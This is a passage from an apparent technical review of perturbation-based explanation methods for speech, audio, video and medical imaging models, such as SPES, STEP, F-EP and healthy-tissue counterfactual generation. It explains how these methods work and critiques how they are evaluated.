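Average values avoid this problem. Fucci and colleagues also argue that inputs masked this way are not off-distribution, because their models were trained with SpecAugment, a common technique that replaces parts of each training spectrogram with the same average value. This is a good argument for the choice of value, but it is weaker for the shape of the masks, because SpecAugment hides a few complete strips of time or frequency, whereas SPES hides about half of the spectrogram in small irregular patches.

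Another option is to add noise. The Bubble Noise technique, which Fucci and colleagues used for comparison, covers the spectrogram with white noise except in randomly placed oval openings. Everyday recordings contain noise, so a recogniser's training data probably included it. But noise adds energy instead of removing it, and some speech sounds, such as "s", are bursts of noise.

The choice of replacement affects the explanation as much as it does for images. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tried five replacements in SoundLIME on a network that detects singing: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, and random noise. They listed the three most influential of ten segments for each of eight excerpts, and the lists for different replacements had little in common. The excerpt's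 average was the most suitable replacement for slices of time, judged against annotations of where the singing was.

They found that the lists became stable only from about 50,000 altered copies, so they used 70,000 for each explanation to rule out chance as the cause of the differences. Ten segments allow only 1,024 on/off patterns, so querying each pattern once would have removed the randomness with far fewer queries.

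### Pitch, speaking style and emotion

Pitch, speed and tone of voice run through the whole utterance, so they cannot be masked in one region of the spectrogram. They have to be altered instead, for example by raising the pitch a few semitones or resynthesising the sentence in a flat voice. The altered input is still complete speech, and it is easy to see whether the prediction depends on pitch. However, there is no neutral pitch to substitute, and raising the pitch may have a different effect from lowering it. Simple pitch-shifting software also moves the formants, which makes the speaker sound smaller or larger.

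Whether such inputs are off-distribution depends on how the model was trained. The singing detector that Mishra, Benetos and colleagues examined was trained on pitch-shifted and time-stretched music, so neither change would be off-distribution for it. This training may also have made it less sensitive to pitch.

Removing frequency bands is a poor substitute for changing the pitch. Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025), in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, explained emotion recognisers by removing eight 1,000 Hz bands. They describe the upper bands as high-pitched and link them to happy speech. But listeners perceive the fundamental frequency as pitch, and the figures they give for it, 90 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women, are well inside the lowest band. Removing that band would not remove the pitch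 either, because listeners can infer it from the spacing of the remaining harmonics, as they do on the telephone.

The "distribution shift" in their title refers to differences between collections of recordings, not to unnatural inputs created by the explanation method. They used three collections of acted speech, one in German and two in English, and explained ten utterances per emotion from each. A statistical test found no significant difference between the band weights in 8 of 12 comparisons of two models on the same collection, and in only 9 of 24 comparisons of the same model on two collections.

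Hjuler and colleagues conclude that the explanations are less robust to a change of dataset than to a change of model. The evidence is thin, because a test with ten utterances per group can easily miss a real difference. A model might also rely on different frequencies in different languages or recording conditions, in which case the explanations should change. The experiment does not show how an emotion recogniser behaves when a whole frequency band is missing from a voice.

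### Why a transcript is harder to explain than a label

The effect of a perturbation is harder to measure for a speech recogniser than for a singing detector. The detector returns one number, which might fall from 0.9 to 0.4, but the recogniser returns a sentence, and the number of words may change. *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) gives the example of "I'd like an apple" and "I like apple". In a position-by-position comparison, the third word changes from "an" to "apple", even though the recogniser got "apple" right.

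A program therefore has to realign the two sentences by finding the fewest substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one into the other. Here it needs one substitution and one deletion. Dividing these two errors by the four words of the original gives a word error rate of 50%. When most of the words have changed, several alignments can be equally short, so it is unclear which new word replaced the old one.

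The words also depend on each other. Most modern recognisers write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each prediction on both the sound and the text so far. If noise covers the last word of "thank you very much", the recogniser may still write "much" because the earlier words make it likely. Leave-one-out would then give the sound of "much" no importance, even if that sound alone would have been enough to identify the word. It can also give a masked region importance for words whose own sound was intact, because if masking changes the first word of a sentence, later words may change too.

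Wu and colleagues avoid realigning single words by explaining the transcript as a whole. They look for a set of frames, each about 32 milliseconds long, that is enough to produce an acceptable transcript when the rest of the waveform is silent. Their program ranks the frames by importance and adds them one by one, starting with the most important, until the transcript is acceptable. The transcript must either match the original exactly, under a strict criterion, or be similar in meaning, under a lenient one that uses Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as vectors, to measure similarity.

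One of their rankings gives each frame a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other frames that must be silent before silencing this one changes the transcript. A frame scores 1 if silencing it alone changes the transcript, and 1/3 if two others must be silent first. The ranking therefore gives some credit to back-up evidence, which leave-one-out would miss.

These "minimal" explanations were long. Across 100 recordings, the sets built from the responsibility ranking contained an average of 92% of the frames under the strict criterion. Wu and colleagues considered a different ranking with the lenient criterion the best compromise, but those sets still contained 56% of the frames. A whole sentence depends on nearly every moment of speech, so these explanations do little to help a user who wants to know why one word came out wrong. The sets agreed closely between different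 recognisers, partly because two sets that each contain 92% of a recording must have at least 84% of it in common.

### SPES, step by step

SPES explains one token at a time and treats the earlier text as a second input alongside the sound.

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. The number stops growing after 7.5 seconds of speech for transcription and 5 for translation, because a longer recording would have too many combinations to sample.
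2. Make 20,000 altered copies. Each patch has a 50% chance of being set to zero in each copy.
3. Give the model an altered copy together with the original text up to the token in question, and record the probability of every possible next token.
4. Measure how far these probabilities have moved from the original ones.
5. Score each cell of the spectrogram by the average movement over all the copies in which it was masked.
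6. Restore the full spectrogram and mask the earlier tokens instead. SPES makes 2,000 such copies and gives each token a 40% chance of removal.
7. Rescale the map of the sound and the map of the text to a common range from 0 to 1.

Step 3 removes the need for realignment, since the model always predicts the same position in the same sentence. This is somewhat artificial, because in normal use a recogniser that had mistranscribed the beginning of a sentence would base its next predictions on that mistake.

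The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) · ln[ p(w) / p̃(w) ]

where p(w) is the original probability of token w, p̃(w) is its probability after masking, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.8 for "no" and 0.1 each for "so" and "know". If masking lowers "no" to 0.4 and raises "so" to 0.5, the divergence is 0.39. If it lowers "no" to 0.4 and raises both rivals to 0.3, the divergence is 0.33. The probability of "no" falls equally in both cases, so a method that tracked only the chosen token would not tell them apart. In the researchers' deletion tests, SPES did worse when they replaced the divergence with this simpler measure.

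Divergence has a drawback too, because it cannot be negative. If masking some background noise raised the probability of "no" from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowered each rival to 0.025, the divergence would be 0.14. The noise would then appear important on the map, in the same colour as the evidence for the word.

The maps agree well with phonetics. Fucci and colleagues averaged them over 143 occurrences of "so" and 46 of "no". The average maps for both words had peaks around 500 and 1,200 Hz, which fit their shared vowel. The map for "so" also had high scores above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy, and the map for "no" had a peak near 300 Hz, where the murmur of an "n" is strongest. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, though an accurate recogniser is unlikely to use entirely different cues.

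The text maps show where the model relied on earlier text. For punctuation marks and the word "years", the important cells were scattered over the spectrogram. The model often predicted "years" from a number just before it, a closing bracket from the opening one, and a question mark from an earlier "what". A user who saw only the sound map for "years" might think the explanation had failed.

SPES perturbs sound and text separately because perturbing them together gave much worse results in validation. As a result, if the sound of a word and the text before it would each be enough to predict it, both get low scores, as with the disease that shows in both lungs. The rescaling can hide this because it first gives both maps the same mean and spread, so a map built from tiny divergences can look as vivid as one built from large ones.

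SPES is also slow, since it needs thousands of queries per sentence. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) investigated a faster substitute, the attention weights that the model already computes to combine information from different moments of the recording as it writes each token. These weights captured only about half of the relevance that SPES assigned to the input. Because the weights were compared against SPES, this figure measures agreement between the two methods and doesn't show which was more accurate.

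Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, prefer attention, partly because masking can break the continuity of speech. Their method combines attention weights with gradients and a few internal ablations, and it outperformed LIME and SHAP on all five measures in their own comparison on two recognisers. But their two measures of faithfulness also perturb the input, so the problem they see in perturbation methods affects their evaluation too.

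### Why one word and not another

Italian has two words for "curious", "curiosa" for a woman and "curioso" for a man, but the English sentence "I am curious" does not reveal the speaker's gender. A SPES map for "curiosa" therefore mixes the reasons for translating "curious" with the reasons for choosing the feminine form. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts SPES to isolate the choice of form by comparing the word the model produced, the target t, with an alternative, the foil f.

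Comparing words requires the probability of each whole word, but the models produce tokens, which can be parts of words. Multiplying the token probabilities can overstate a word's probability because longer words may begin with the same tokens. For example, the product for "professore" (a male professor) would include the probability of "professoressa" (a female professor). Conti and colleagues correct for this by accounting for how likely the next token is to start a new word or be a punctuation mark.

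They also needed a new score. Research on text models generally uses the difference between the two changes in probability:

difference score = [ p(t) − p̃(t) ] − [ p(f) − p̃(f) ]

Conti and colleagues use the target's share of the two words' combined probability, and measure how much that share falls:

relative score = p(t) / [ p(t) + p(f) ] − p̃(t) / [ p̃(t) + p̃(f) ]

Suppose that region A of the spectrogram contains the sound of the word "curious" and region B a cue to the speaker's gender.

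| Region masked | p("curiosa") | p("curioso") | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.01 | | |
| A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Masking A makes both words ten times less likely and does not affect the choice between them. The difference score still ranks A first, because "curiosa" was much more likely to begin with and so its probability fell further. The relative score ranks B first. Real maps show the same pattern. In translations from English to French, maps made with the difference score correlated at 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. When Conti and colleagues removed the highlighted regions, the regions from the relative score proved more specific to grammatical gender.

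The relative score becomes unreliable when both words are very unlikely. If masking a region left "curiosa" at 0.0001 and "curioso" at 0.0003, the score would be 0.73, higher than for B, although the model would write neither word. Conti and colleagues suggest that the method could also explain why a model chose "plain" over "plane" or a formal "you" over an informal one, but they have not tested either use.

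### Listening to an explanation or reading it

*Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that explanations of audio models should often be audible, especially for non-experts. Reading a spectrogram takes training, and a doctor who sees a coloured rectangle between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz may not know what it would sound like. Anyone can listen to a single cough or a drum track.

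Whether people can listen to an explanation depends largely on the units it uses. Time slices, separated sources and whole coughs can be played directly. SPES patches are harder to play because the type of spectrogram that speech models use discards information needed to rebuild the waveform. Even with a good reconstruction, scattered 16-cell patches would probably sound like faint chirps, and the formants that SPES picks out are much easier to see than to hear.

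Sound also conveys numbers poorly. CoughLIME plays the most important units together, so a listener cannot tell which one had the largest weight or which ones counted against the diagnosis. Wullenweber and colleagues therefore add a picture that marks the parts favouring a positive result in green and those favouring a negative one in red.

Listeners also fill in gaps. When a cough covers a speech sound in a sentence, people often report hearing the missing sound, much as a recogniser restores a word from its context. Someone who listens to an explanation with parts removed may therefore hear more speech than it contains. It is an open question whether people understand a model better after listening to an explanation or looking at one. Wullenweber and colleagues left tests with doctors and lay listeners to future work, and Ranjan and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation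 of their visual maps.

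## Perturbing video

Video has a time axis, like audio, and shows opaque objects, like a photograph. A network that classifies video usually takes a fixed number of frames sampled from the clip, often 8 or 16, and returns a probability for each action or object it was trained to recognize. An explanation of its output has to show both when and where the evidence appeared.

### How many units a clip contains

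Dividing an image into 14 by 14 patches gives 196 units, and dividing sixteen video frames the same way gives 3,136. The number of on/off patterns rises from about 10⁵⁹ to about 10⁹⁴⁴, so any method can sample only a tiny fraction of them in either case. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), which adapts LIME, SHAP and four other removal methods to video, reports that LIME's public software for images makes 1,000 altered copies by default. LIME fits one weight per patch, so that is about five copies per weight for the image but only one for every three weights for the video. With fewer copies than weights, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, because many different sets of weights fit the model's outputs perfectly. Keeping five copies per weight for the video would require running the model about 16,000 times.

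Redundancy is also a problem for small patches. If a ball is visible in all 16 frames, covering it in one of them barely changes the output. Leave-one-out then scores every patch near zero, as it did with the disease that showed in both lungs.

Grouping patches reduces both problems. One way to group them is with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A program divides the first frame into 196 patches and moves each one along with the flow, so a patch that starts on a hand stays on the hand. This produces 196 tubes through time instead of 3,136 separate patches. The method assumes that everything important is visible in the first frame, that the flow estimate is accurate and that the video has no cuts. Gaya-Morey and colleagues show a clip in which a person appears only later and ends up covered by a large region that belongs to something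 else. A tube that spans the whole clip also gets a single score, which doesn't show when the tube's contents mattered. Cutting each tube into four successive pieces would restore some of the timing but increase the number of units to 784.

For their version of LIME, Gaya-Morey and colleagues instead grouped pixels of similar colour that were close together in space and time into about 200 regions, which can begin and end at any frame. The regions depend on the segmentation program, and *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (2019) had already warned that the instability of LIME's image segments would carry over to video. Running LIME on single frames taken at regular intervals, as *STAA* (2024) describes, takes less computation but cannot explain a prediction that depends on change between frames.

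Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on three networks and 90 clips. LIME did best on deletion and insertion tests, but these tests used the same kind of blur as the explanations, which may have favoured the methods that rely on it. The highest point of a map fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the action in at most 53% of cases.

### What it means to remove a frame

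Suppose a network must distinguish opening a door from closing it. Eight frames show a door at angles from 0° to 70° in steps of 10°, and the explanation method removes the fourth, which shows it at 30°.

| Replacement | Appearance | Motion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the frame | Edges disappear but rough shapes remain | A smeared door may still seem to move | Unchanged |
| Repeat the previous frame | Realistic | The door pauses at 20°, then jumps to 40° | Unchanged |
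| Insert the average of all eight frames | Faint doors at eight angles at once | A flash interrupts the swing | Unchanged |
| Drop the frame | Realistic | The door jumps from 20° to 40° without a pause | One frame shorter, so the door opens faster |

The output could therefore drop because the view of the door is missing, or because of the pause, the flash or the change of speed. A network that only accepts eight frames cannot process the shortened clip unless the program repeats another frame or samples the video again. Researchers face the same choice between masking content and removing it from the input when they test video explanations by deletion.

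None of the four replacements hides the direction of the swing, because the other seven frames still show it. Leave-one-out could therefore suggest that no single frame matters, even though only the order of the frames distinguishes opening from closing. Repeating one frame eight times would remove the direction and leave a motionless, half-open door. Playing the clip backwards would test the order directly without altering any frame, but it would not show which frames mattered. Some reversed clips also show impossible events, such as spilled water flowing back into a glass.

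In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) replace each removed frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame. They reject black and average frames because these are off-distribution, blended frames because they leave ghost images, and shuffled frames because they create movements that never happened. They argue that copying reduces motion to exactly zero, but this is true only within a run of identical copies. If the method keeps only the second and seventh frames of the door clip, the network receives four frames of the door at 10° and then four at 60°, so the door still opens, but in a single jump.

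### Extremal perturbation, step by step

Extremal perturbation searches for a single small mask that preserves the prediction as well as possible, instead of sampling on/off patterns. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced it for images in 2019. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to video under the name STEP, and *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested it more widely.

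1. Give each pixel of each frame a mask value between 0 (blur it) and 1 (keep it). To limit the search, the program adjusts a coarser mask and enlarges it. For 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, the coarse mask has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 values.
2. Build the altered clip by mixing each pixel with its blurred version in the proportion that the mask sets.
3. Apply an area limit, such as 20% of all the pixels in the clip. The program sorts the mask values from highest to lowest and compares them with a list that has ones in the first 20% of places and zeros in the rest. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For a mask of ten values, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and seven zeros, it is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.14.
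4. Apply a smoothness term. The program moves a small ellipsoid through space and time, averages the mask values inside it at each position, and pushes the highest averages towards 1. Scattered pixels fill little of the ellipsoid, so the term favours solid tubes that last for several frames.
5. Calculate how the output and both penalties would change with each mask value, adjust the mask, and repeat.
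6. Run the search with several area limits (5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in the 2021 paper) and add up the masks. Regions that survive even the strictest limit get the highest scores.

In symbols, STEP minimises

λ₁ ‖sort(M) − r‖² + λ₂ ‖sort(M ∗ K) − r′‖² − f(M ⊗ X)

where M is the mask, r and r′ are the lists of ones and zeros, M ∗ K is the set of averages over the ellipsoid K, and f(M ⊗ X) is the probability of the explained class for the altered clip. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The area limit applies to the clip as a whole, so the mask can keep most of one frame and nothing of another.

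Li and colleagues correctly describe STEP as independent of the network's architecture, but step 5 uses gradients, so STEP, unlike LIME, needs access to the network's internals.

The smoothness term is included because searching for a mask that raises the output is much like searching for an adversarial input, which fools a network through changes that mean nothing to a person. Without the term, the masks for one network clustered in the first and last frames, and those for another in the first few.

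In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues tested how often the highest point of a map fell inside a box annotators had drawn around the relevant person or object. UCF101-24 contains clips of 24 actions, many of them sports, and EPIC-Kitchens contains cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. The R(2+1)D network processes space and time together in convolutional layers, whereas VGG16LSTM processes one frame after another. The comparison included an ordinary Gaussian blur of the mask over time, and the results shown here for that blur use the best of three widths.

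| Dataset and network | No smoothing over time | Gaussian smoothing | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | 47.6% | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| UCF101-24, VGG16LSTM | 47.2% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| EPIC-Kitchens objects, R(2+1)D | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| EPIC-Kitchens objects, VGG16LSTM | 6.1% | 8.1% | 9.1% |

STEP clearly led in only one of the four cases, and simple blurring beat it in another. The kitchen results are so low that differences of a point or two mean little. The test also measures plausibility. In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues found that the regions that mattered most to a network could be background objects, such as the backboard in a basketball clip. A map that correctly highlighted the backboard would fail a test based on a box around the player.

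### Filtering the mask by frequency

*Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the area limit but smooths the mask differently. Its method, F-EP, applies a discrete cosine transform to the gradient that updates the mask, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves across the frame and through time. Low frequencies describe broad shapes that change slowly, and high frequencies describe fine detail and flicker. F-EP keeps a share of the lowest frequencies and sometimes some of the highest, discards the rest, transforms the result back and updates the mask. Because the transform is linear, filtering every update has the same effect as filtering the mask itself. In the best setting for EPIC-Kitchens, F-EP kept the lowest 70% of frequencies along each of the three axes, or about 34% of all the waves (0.7³).

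Lin and colleagues argue that an explanation of a video should be spatiotemporally consistent, meaning that it should follow the relevant person or object through the clip. They propose a measure of this:

STC = the number of pixels that lie inside an annotated box and have a mask value of at least τ

where τ is a threshold. Despite the name, nothing in the formula compares one frame with the next. A map that alternates between a gymnast's left and right sides can score the same as one that stays on the left. The formula also has no penalty for highlighting pixels outside the box, so a map that covered the whole picture would get the maximum score. Like the test with boxes in the 2020 paper, it measures plausibility.

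On UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, F-EP scored 67.0% for consistency and STEP scored 63.8%. When the researchers showed the network only what each map highlighted, it was correct 73.4% of the time with F-EP and 67.1% with STEP. On EPIC-Kitchens, F-EP's consistency was 67.8% and STEP's was 61.0%, but accuracy was nearly the same (44.4% and 43.8%).

### Does smoothness make a map more faithful?

Smoothness can help if it rules out masks that work only by fooling the network. The accuracy gain on UCF101-24 is some evidence of this. Li and colleagues (2021) also found that the smoothness term improved STEP's insertion scores for R(2+1)D, for example from 0.761 to 0.805 on UCF101-24.

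Li and colleagues point out, however, that the insertion test itself seems biased towards smooth maps, because restoring a continuous region triggers the network's response sooner than restoring scattered pixels does. The classes in Something-Something V2 describe ways of handling objects, which usually cannot be recognised from a single frame. With R(2+1)D, Grad-CAM produces only two different maps for 16 frames, yet it scored 0.54 on this dataset, well ahead of STEP's 0.39. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may really rely on continuous regions, but the scores could equally reflect the test's bias towards them.

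Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent explanation may be less faithful. In one example, a noisy map that included parts of the background preserved a probability of 1.0, while the smoother F-EP map preserved 0.85. With a different network on UCF101-24, Grad-CAM++ preserved the correct answer more often than F-EP (74.8% against 71.0%), although its consistency score was much lower (17.4% against 74.6%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the background often reveals the action. If so, the F-EP maps followed the person while the network was using the background.

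F-EP also highlighted something in every frame of the kitchen clips, even those without the object. STEP has a similar bias. In the 2020 version, its ellipsoid spans 7 of the 16 frames, so a cue in only one frame can raise the average inside the ellipsoid to at most about a quarter. Smoothness therefore builds in the assumption that evidence lasts across frames. It makes maps easier to read, but it improves faithfulness only when the network uses lasting evidence.

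### Work since 2021

The most direct successor to STEP is the method of Vasu and colleagues, which jointly optimises an appearance mask that blurs pixels and a motion mask that freezes frames. For networks that predict a noun and a verb separately, such as "plate" and "put down", the noun's probability is meant to guide the appearance mask and the verb's the motion mask. The separation is only partial, because each mask responds about as strongly to the other's target as to its own. For networks that predict a single label, the method pulls the motion mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement, which partly assumes that those frames matter to the prediction.

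On EPIC-Kitchens, the appearance mask kept 10% of the pixels, compared with 66% for STEP, and removing the pixels it highlighted lowered the network's confidence more than removing those highlighted by STEP. The difference in size may partly come from the settings, since the original STEP paper used limits of 5% to 20%. For clips labelled "wash", the motion mask kept on average fewer than one of the eight frames while the network stayed about 90% confident, so the network may recognise washing from a still image of the scene.

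The method did worse where frame order matters. On Something-Something V2, the motion mask selected about 22% of the frames. When one network was given only those frames, it kept its original prediction in just 13% of clips, so they were seldom enough on their own. They were often necessary, though, since freezing them changed the prediction in 62% of clips.

Explanation methods that don't perturb the input can also be biased toward particular frames. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) examined networks that scan a video as one long sequence. They found that Layer-CAM, another gradient method, ranked the first frame highest in 87% of 300 clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Their method, which reads contributions from the network's internal state, reduced the figure to 28%.

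### Medical video

None of these papers tested its method on medical video. Their clips show sports, cooking, household tasks and people handling objects, and the results may not carry over to video of the heart or colon.

In echocardiography, ultrasound video of the heart, the choice of replacement would matter a lot. Doctors use these videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 ml when fullest and 50 ml when emptiest, the fraction is 58%. Suppose a network measures the two volumes much as a doctor would, and an explanation method replaces the emptiest frame with its neighbour, which shows 54 ml. The estimate falls only to 55%, so the frame looks unimportant even though the measurement depends on it. Freezing a whole contraction would remove more evidence, but it would also show a heart that briefly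 stops. Dropping frames would make the heart seem to beat faster.

Endoscopy is a harder case for smooth masks and for regions that follow motion. A polyp may be visible only briefly as the camera passes and may not appear in the first frame, and the bowel wall changes shape as it moves.

Vasu and colleagues name surgical video as a possible use of their method. Separate masks could show whether a network recognises a step of an operation by the instrument in view or by how the surgeon moves it. A network that relied on the instrument alone could mislabel moments when the surgeon holds it without using it. But the method works with eight frames, and they say it does not suit longer interactions. A stage of an operation can take many minutes.

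## Perturbing medical images and patient records

Dark areas on a chest X-ray show where little tissue blocked the beam, so a black square in the middle of a lung looks like a pocket of air with straight sides, which does not occur in patients. To measure how much a lesion affected a prediction, an explanation method needs the same scan with healthy tissue in the lesion's place. No such scan exists, so a generative model has to produce it.

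Some diseases can show up in an image as something missing. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus and displays it as an image. In some patients, the wave of pressure that should follow a swallow is missing. Setting that area to zero hardly changes the image, so it gets almost no importance even though it shows the disease. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can likewise appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary.

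Geiger and colleagues propose three conditions for a replacement image. It must give the model no evidence of the disease, look like a real scan, and stay close to the patient's own scan. A black image meets at most the first condition. A healthy person's scan can meet the first two, but that person's anatomy differs from the patient's, so much of the difference between the two scans is unrelated to the disease.

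### Filling a lesion with healthy tissue

An early method by Uzunova and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They trained it only on healthy people, on the assumption that it would then rebuild a patient's scan without the lesion. A mask value m sets how much of the original each pixel keeps:

new pixel = m · original + (1 − m) · rebuilt healthy version

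If a lesion pixel has a brightness of 200, its healthy version has a brightness of 120 and m is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), mixing in the healthy version worked better than using a constant value or a blur, although none of the explanations was satisfactory. In *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020) instead filled the removed regions using the surrounding tissue, because noise and blurring create anatomically implausible artefacts.

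Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) used one to erase lesions from mammograms.

1. Train the model on mammograms without any findings. The program adds noise to each image, and the model learns to predict the noise.
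2. Take a mammogram with a lesion and use the box that an annotator drew around it.
3. Start from random noise and have the model remove a little of it.
4. Outside the box, overwrite the result with the patient's own pixels, plus as much noise as the image should still contain at that stage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no noise remains, which took 500 repetitions.

Step 4 gives the model the patient's real tissue at every stage, so it can continue ducts and folds into the gap. It also keeps everything outside the box unchanged. Someone must draw the box first, but *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites a method from 2024 that removes tumours after training only on labels for whole images.

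Garcia and colleagues made their images to train better cancer detectors, not to explain a detector's predictions. The review *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) likewise presents infilling with healthy tissue as a way to prepare scans for other software, such as programs that outline organs or plan treatment. Images good enough for these purposes can still contain small artefacts that affect a classifier's output.

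### Making a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of an image that would receive a different prediction. Infilling changes only a region that someone has chosen, whereas a search for a counterfactual image can change any part of the scan. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, describe the usual search as finding the image x′ that minimises

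distance(x, x′) − λ · p(healthy | x′)

where x is the original, p is the classifier's probability and λ sets how much a changed prediction is worth compared with staying close to the original. Searching over raw pixels would probably find an adversarial input, so most methods use a generative model to keep the result realistic.

Geiger and colleagues tried two approaches. In the first, an autoencoder turns the scan into a code, the program adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves to "healthy", and the autoencoder turns the new code back into an image. In the second, which doesn't use the classifier, the program adds noise to the scan up to a fixed level, and a diffusion model removes the noise while steering towards the healthy class. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses the second approach with a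 noise setting of 0.5 for chest X-rays and 0.3 for skin images. More noise removes more of the disease, but also more of the detail specific to the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model.

A search guided by the classifier changes whatever the classifier relies on, which could be a scanner label. A method that doesn't use the classifier estimates how the patient would look if healthy. If the prediction then stays the same, that is a useful warning that the model is relying on something other than what changed. Developers can also show counterfactual images directly to users, and researchers have compared them with LIME in a user study.

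### How generated images mislead

A generator can remove more from an image than the disease. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes pneumothorax (collapsed lung) detectors that rely on the chest drains doctors use to treat the condition. Healthy people do not have chest drains, so a generator that makes the whole chest look healthy may remove the drain as well as the pneumothorax. The predicted probability then falls, and a doctor comparing the two images may conclude that the model had detected the pneumothorax, even if it had relied on the drain.

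Methods that rebuild the whole image can also change unrelated anatomy, such as ribs, blood vessels or tissue texture far from the disease. Geiger and colleagues tested the difference between each scan and its generated healthy version as a heat map. Between 87% and 97% of the total difference was outside the area experts had outlined, depending on the generator and scan type. A developer can estimate how these changes affect predictions by running healthy scans through the generator, since any change in the predictions then comes from the generator alone.

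Large lesions are harder to replace than small ones. Six radiologists rated 100 of the mammograms that Garcia and colleagues altered, and gave lower ratings when the filled area was larger. They gave the highest ratings to images of the densest breasts, possibly because dense breasts were more common in the training data. In a separate blind test, a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real healthy mammograms. The altered ones scored slightly lower both for realism and for how healthy the tissue in the box looked.

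The generator's training data may also contain too few or too many examples of a disease. Sobieski and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary lung-screening scans, including scans with nodules (small round growths in the lung). They argue that it will still fill a gap with healthy tissue because nodules rarely exceed 0.1% of lung volume. The remaining failures mostly involved rare, unusually large nodules, which the generator reconstructed poorly. Their argument also would not apply to emphysema, which can affect much of both lungs and is common among the smokers who attend screening.

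### Lesions smaller than a unit

Suppose a lesion fills 0.1% of an image and LIME cuts the image into 50 equal regions. Each region is 2% of the image, so a lesion within one region takes up one twentieth of it. Removing that region removes 19 times as much healthy tissue as lesion. If LIME replaces the region with black, most of the change in the model's output may come from blacking out healthy tissue. If the lesion lies where four regions meet, it may take up only one eightieth of each.

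For the lesion to fill half of its region, LIME would need 500 regions. At five altered copies per region, that means running the model 2,500 times instead of 250. Super-pixels that follow the lesion's outline would help, but the segmentation program may not be able to find the outline of a faint lesion. Healthy-tissue infilling also reduces the problem. It replaces the surrounding tissue with something similar, so the lesion is the main change, but the heat map would still colour the whole region.

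Diffuse disease creates the opposite problem. Suppose that 30 of the 50 regions are diseased, and the model reports disease if it finds at least ten of them. Removing one region doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives every region a score of zero. LIME does little better if it removes each region with a probability of one half, because about 98% of the copies still contain ten or more diseased regions. If the total effect on the output is 0.9, each diseased region's Shapley value is 0.03. These values are correct, but the resulting map is faint and even, and shows little more than that the disease is widespread.

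Infilling also works poorly for diffuse disease, because the generator has little healthy tissue to work from. A counterfactual image of the whole chest is more suitable, though it will be hard to tell which of the many changes altered the prediction.

### Volumes and multi-sequence MRI

A CT scan is a stack of images, so the number of units grows as it does in video. Dividing each side of the volume into ten gives 1,000 blocks. For lungs that hold five litres, each block is 5 ml, the volume of a ball about 2 cm across, and most nodules are smaller. A lesion usually appears in several neighbouring slices, so covering it in one slice may change the prediction little.

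Sobieski and colleagues treat each nodule as a unit instead of using a grid. They examined Sybil, a network that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. Their program builds a scan for every combination of kept and removed nodules, replacing the removed ones with generated tissue, and runs Sybil on each scan. Five nodules give 32 combinations, few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. The program also calculates what share of the predicted risk depends on the nodules. If the risk is 50% with them and 20% without them, their share is 60%.

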